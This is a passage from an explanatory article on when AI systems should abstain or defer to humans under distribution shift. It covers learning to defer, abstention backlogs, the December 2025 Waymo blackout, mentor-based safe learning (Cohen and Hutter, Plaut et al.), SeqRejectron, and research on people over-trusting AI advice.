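The left side is the chance that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the person is right. Suppose a skin clinic sees four kinds of case equally often:

| Case | System right | Doctor right | Decides under an 80% threshold | Decides under learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mole | 95% | 90% | System | System |
| Diagnosis depends on the patient's history | 90% | 98% | System | Doctor |
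| Melanoma without pigment | 65% | 55% | Doctor | System |
| Blurred photograph | 60% | 85% | Doctor | Doctor |

The system alone would be right 78% of the time and the doctor alone 82%. Both rules send half the cases to the doctor, but learning to defer gives 86% accuracy and the threshold gives 81%, which is slightly worse than the doctor alone.

To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the network's list of classes and use the loss

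loss = −log p_y(x) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log p_defer(x)

Training therefore pushes the network towards "defer" on the kinds of case the person gets right. On the blurred photographs, with unlimited data, "defer" would get 0.85/1.85 = 46% of the probability and the best diagnosis 0.60/1.85 = 32%, so the system would hand the case to the person.

Training both parts together also lets a small model specialise. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier limited to a straight boundary fits neither of two patient groups well when trained on both. If an expert can handle the first group perfectly, the classifier should ignore that group and fit the second, which it can do well. Comparing separate confidence scores for the classifier and the expert would not produce this specialisation, because the classifier would already have used its limited capacity on both groups.

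All of this assumes that the training cases, the correct labels and the person's decisions come from the same distribution as later cases. If the clinic buys a new camera and the system's accuracy on typical moles falls from 95% to 50%, the rule will still assign those cases to the system, because the system was more accurate than the doctor on them in training. The doctor's accuracy may change too. Researchers have begun to relax the assumption, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent extensions to data that change over time, a varying set of experts and control over each expert's workload.

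### When many cases need help at once

A shift tends to affect many inputs at once, so abstentions rise just when each abstention matters more. Suppose a screening service receives 1,000 mammograms a day. Its classifier abstains on 100 of them, and the radiologists have time to read 120. A new scanner then raises the number of abstentions to 400 a day, and engineers need five days to correct the problem.

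| Time | Declined per day | Backlog | Wait for the newest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new scanner | 100 | 0 | Same day |
| After 1 day | 400 | 280 | 2.3 days |
| After 5 days | 400 | 1,400 | 11.7 days |
| 30 days after the correction | 100 | 800 | 6.7 days |
| 70 days after the correction | 100 | 0 | Same day |

The backlog from a five-day problem takes ten weeks to clear because the radiologists can take only 20 extra cases a day. To avoid any backlog, the service would need more than three times as many radiologists, most of whom would have little to do on ordinary days.

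The service could instead let the classifier answer more cases. Under Chow's rule this may be correct, since a long wait makes abstaining worse. If an abstention goes from being 20% as bad as an error to 50% as bad, the system should answer at 50% confidence or higher, instead of 80%. However, its confidence is least reliable just after a shift. The service could also send human reviewers the cases where they improve accuracy most. In the skin clinic, the doctor improves accuracy by 25 percentage points on blurred photographs but by only 8 on cases that depend on the patient's history, so a busy doctor should see the blurred photographs first.

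### Robotaxis in a blackout

A power failure that affected nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was an accidental test of deferral for Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The system coped at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director told city supervisors that more and more cars began sending these requests as the blackout continued into the evening.

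Waymo told the state regulator, the CPUC, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. It also explained that a car waits until a remote agent answers its request, which usually happens promptly. A backlog of requests formed that evening, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that some of the stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles, in what Waymo called a "small number of instances". City dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency personnel once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow hotline as well, so the overload also delayed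 efforts to deal with its effects.

Robotaxis also complicate the queue because, unlike mammograms, they can block one another. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that agents may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars did not seem to have had a software failure, and he called the event an "operational management failure". Autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for help when unsure, so in his view the cars abstained as intended and the fallback failed. The public figures do not show how many accidents the cars' caution prevented, so they are not enough to determine whether asking for help less often would have been safer.

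Waymo chose to make its cars request remote help less often by sending them information about regional power failures, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. A company director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that in such an outage "they don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". This reduces the load on the fallback by relying on the cars' own ability to handle one kind of shift, which the company could identify after it had happened. A different shift came in November 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets, several robotaxis could not get through and caused traffic jams, and Waymo temporarily paused its service.

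### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are permanent

An agent that learns by trial and error has particular difficulty with mistakes that cannot be corrected afterwards, because it would have to try a catastrophic action to discover that the action is catastrophic. Several theoretical proposals let the agent ask a mentor, usually a person, to act in its place.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that assumes the worst. It tries to maximise its reward as follows:

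1. The agent keeps a list of world-models, which are possible accounts of how its surroundings respond to actions. It gives each a probability and updates these with Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a share β of the probability, such as 95%.
3. It judges each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of those models predicts, and picks the plan for which this lowest figure is highest.
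4. It also draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates the reward if the mentor took over. If this beats the figure from step 3 by more than a random margin, or if that figure is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent is also unlikely to cause any event that has never happened before, even one its designers did not think of.

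The proof of this safety result uses an imaginary world-model that is identical to the true one, except that all reward stops forever once some catastrophe occurs. As long as the catastrophe has never happened, past observations fit both models equally well and cannot rule out the imaginary one. If β is high enough, step 2 includes the imaginary model, and any plan that leads straight to the catastrophe then has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent must choose another plan or ask the mentor.

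If w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the imaginary model, the chance that it ever causes the catastrophe without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / w

With w = 0.001, a β of 95% gives a bound of 50, which guarantees nothing, while a β of 99.999% gives a bound of 0.01. Greater pessimism makes the agent safer but gives it more reason to ask for help.

The list of world-models may include worlds that change over time, so a distribution shift does not by itself invalidate these results. But the list must include the true world, including the way it changes, and a list broad enough to make that plausible is far too large to compute with. The results also give no bound on how long it will take for requests to become rare.

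### Asking only about unfamiliar inputs

Plaut and colleagues, whose work the first section introduced, use a measure of similarity between inputs instead of beliefs about whole worlds. At each of T steps, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Its score is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, which is the product of its chances of avoiding it at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

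The main assumption is *local generalization*. Let μ(x, a) be the chance that action a avoids catastrophe on input x, and m(x) the action that the mentor would take there. For any other input x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

Advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, reusing the advice adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

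Asking a mentor for advice is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs fall into many small regions, each with its own safe action, and advice about one region reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks about a shrinking share of inputs never gets advice in most regions and has to guess there. Plaut and colleagues proved that, over a long enough run, such an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

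The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn, for example one of finite VC dimension when the inputs do not bunch too heavily in a few places. The algorithm combines two reasons for asking:

1. It gives every policy in a representative set a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor for the right action and reduces the weight of the policies that disagree.
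2. At other times it draws a policy according to the weights and looks up that policy's action for the current input.
3. If the mentor has recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks.

The first step keeps mistakes rare, and the third limits the harm from each one. As the planned run gets longer, the extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps spent asking for help both fall towards zero, though perhaps very slowly if each input has many features. The table shows how much longer the run must be to halve each bound, ignoring logarithmic terms.

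| Features per input | To halve the bound on extra risk | To halve the bound on the share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 | 128 times | about 16,000 times |
| 10 | about 2 million times | about 4 trillion times |

These are upper bounds, so an agent might learn faster in practice. But an agent described as "eventually self-sufficient" could still keep asking for help for longer than any organisation could support.

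The first model covers only avoiding catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward, in settings where actions permanently change what is possible later. In the paper's example, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no agent can tell which is which without outside information. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall in reward and its rate of requests for help both approach zero, even if it never meets the same situation twice. Earlier guarantees of this kind assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one.

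Local generalization works worst under a severe shift. If the new inputs look different from the old ones, the agent asks about nearly all of them, which is safe but creates the queue described above. If they look similar but need a different action, the agent follows old advice without asking. For example, an earlier section described dogs that overlap with cats in a network's features. An agent that measured distance in those features would treat such a dog as a familiar cat.

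The mentor has to be competent in the new conditions as well. Both guarantees compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent that matches a dangerous mentor satisfies them. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

### Stopping partway through

A driver or a surgeon makes a long series of decisions, and a system that imitates one can run into trouble partway through. Goel, Pei and Wang (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026) adapted PQ learning to such tasks. Their method, SeqRejectron, uses recordings of an expert's situations and actions in the old environment, but only of the situations in the new one. For a self-driving car entering a new city, the new recordings could be dashcam footage that does not show how the driver turned the wheel.

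1. Find all the policies in a given class that match the expert's recorded actions in the old environment, and choose one to follow.
2. Using the new recordings, select a few of the other matching policies as *validators*, favouring those that reveal disagreements early.
3. Follow the chosen policy for as long as every validator would take the same action. Stop at the first disagreement.

The expert's own policy is among the matching ones if the class contains it, but which one is unknown, so the validators have to stop the system before it departs from any matching policy. A small number of validators is enough. If 20 validators and one rival are drawn at random from the same pool of policies, then by symmetry the rival has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being the first to disagree with the chosen policy. Goel and colleagues extended this argument to show that suitably selected sets of 20 validators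 stop too late for any given rival on at most 5% of the new recordings on average, however long the task is.

The system then rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new environment its costs before stopping are close to the expert's. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would also work, but the number of recordings needed would grow with the square of the number of steps. With SeqRejectron, that number need not grow with the number of steps, provided the total cost of a run is bounded and the same policy is used at every step.

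Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on a simulated lunar lander. They trained it on 30 landings without wind and gave it 30 unlabelled landings with wind and a stronger initial push. Across 20 trials with three validators, with a suitable tolerance for disagreement, it almost never handed over in calm conditions but often did in the wind. A higher tolerance made handovers rarer and raised the average cost towards that of a learner that never stopped.

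The method needs recordings of a competent expert in the new environment, so it suits a planned move to a new city better than a sudden blackout. Its basic guarantee also counts only harm that occurs before the system stops. Suppose a car enters an icy bend too fast on 100 trips, and each time the system stops driving just before the car would skid. If ten of those trips then end in a crash, none of the crashes count.

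To deal with this, Goel and colleagues also analysed *switched regret*, which compares a complete trip in which the expert takes over when the system stops with one that the expert drives from the start. The ten crashes now count if the expert would have avoided them by driving from the start. SeqRejectron can keep switched regret low too, so it should rarely hand over when it is too late for the expert to prevent a crash. However, the calculation assumes that the expert takes control immediately, so it would not cover the minutes that a robotaxi spends blocking a junction while it waits for an agent.

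Whether stopping is safe depends on where the system stops and how soon help arrives. A car can pull over safely on a quiet road, but stopping in front of a fire engine can do harm. An operator has to plan for this before the distribution shift occurs, for example by making the system check its uncertainty early enough that it can still reach a safe place.

### Whether the person is an independent check

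A person who takes over should not simply repeat the system's mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on how AI advice affects judgement. Each participant got six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

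The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | No money at stake: without AI, with AI | Money at stake: without AI, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36%, 6% | not tested |
| 1b: prepared AI answers, on request | 44%, 3% | not tested |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17%, 1% | 21%, 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with payment reminders | 32%, 2% | 41%, 8% |
| 4: as 3, with AI answers shown automatically | 35%, 1% | 39%, 7% |

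When no money was at stake in the third experiment, people without AI answered 68% of the questions and got 59% of those answers wrong. People with AI answered 98% and got 89% of those wrong. They also gave fewer right answers in total, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would otherwise have been right. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, participants' average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

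Having money at stake helped a little. People asked for advice less often and were right more often, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

These people were poor at catching an AI's confident wrong answers. This matters for abstention because no confidence score catches every error. If a system answers when it should have abstained, a person reviewing the answer may accept it and become more confident.

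The AI in the experiments always gave an answer, so the results apply less directly to cases where the system abstains. A radiologist who receives a mammogram with no suggested reading is more like the participants without AI. The effect might return if the system includes a tentative answer, even one marked as uncertain, but Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test advice that is usually right, though stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly. The film questions involved no professional expertise.

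The effect could also undermine learning to defer. A hospital that measures its doctors' accuracy when they work alone may overestimate their accuracy after they see the system's answer. To avoid this, it could measure their accuracy under the conditions in which they will work, or hide the system's answer until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

Cohen and Hutter identify a different weakness in human oversight, which is that a mentor who can act safely may not recognise when someone else's sequence of actions will end in disaster. A surgeon who would never begin a dangerous procedure might still approve it step by step if a machine proposed it. Their agent therefore lets the mentor choose the action instead of asking the mentor to approve its plan.
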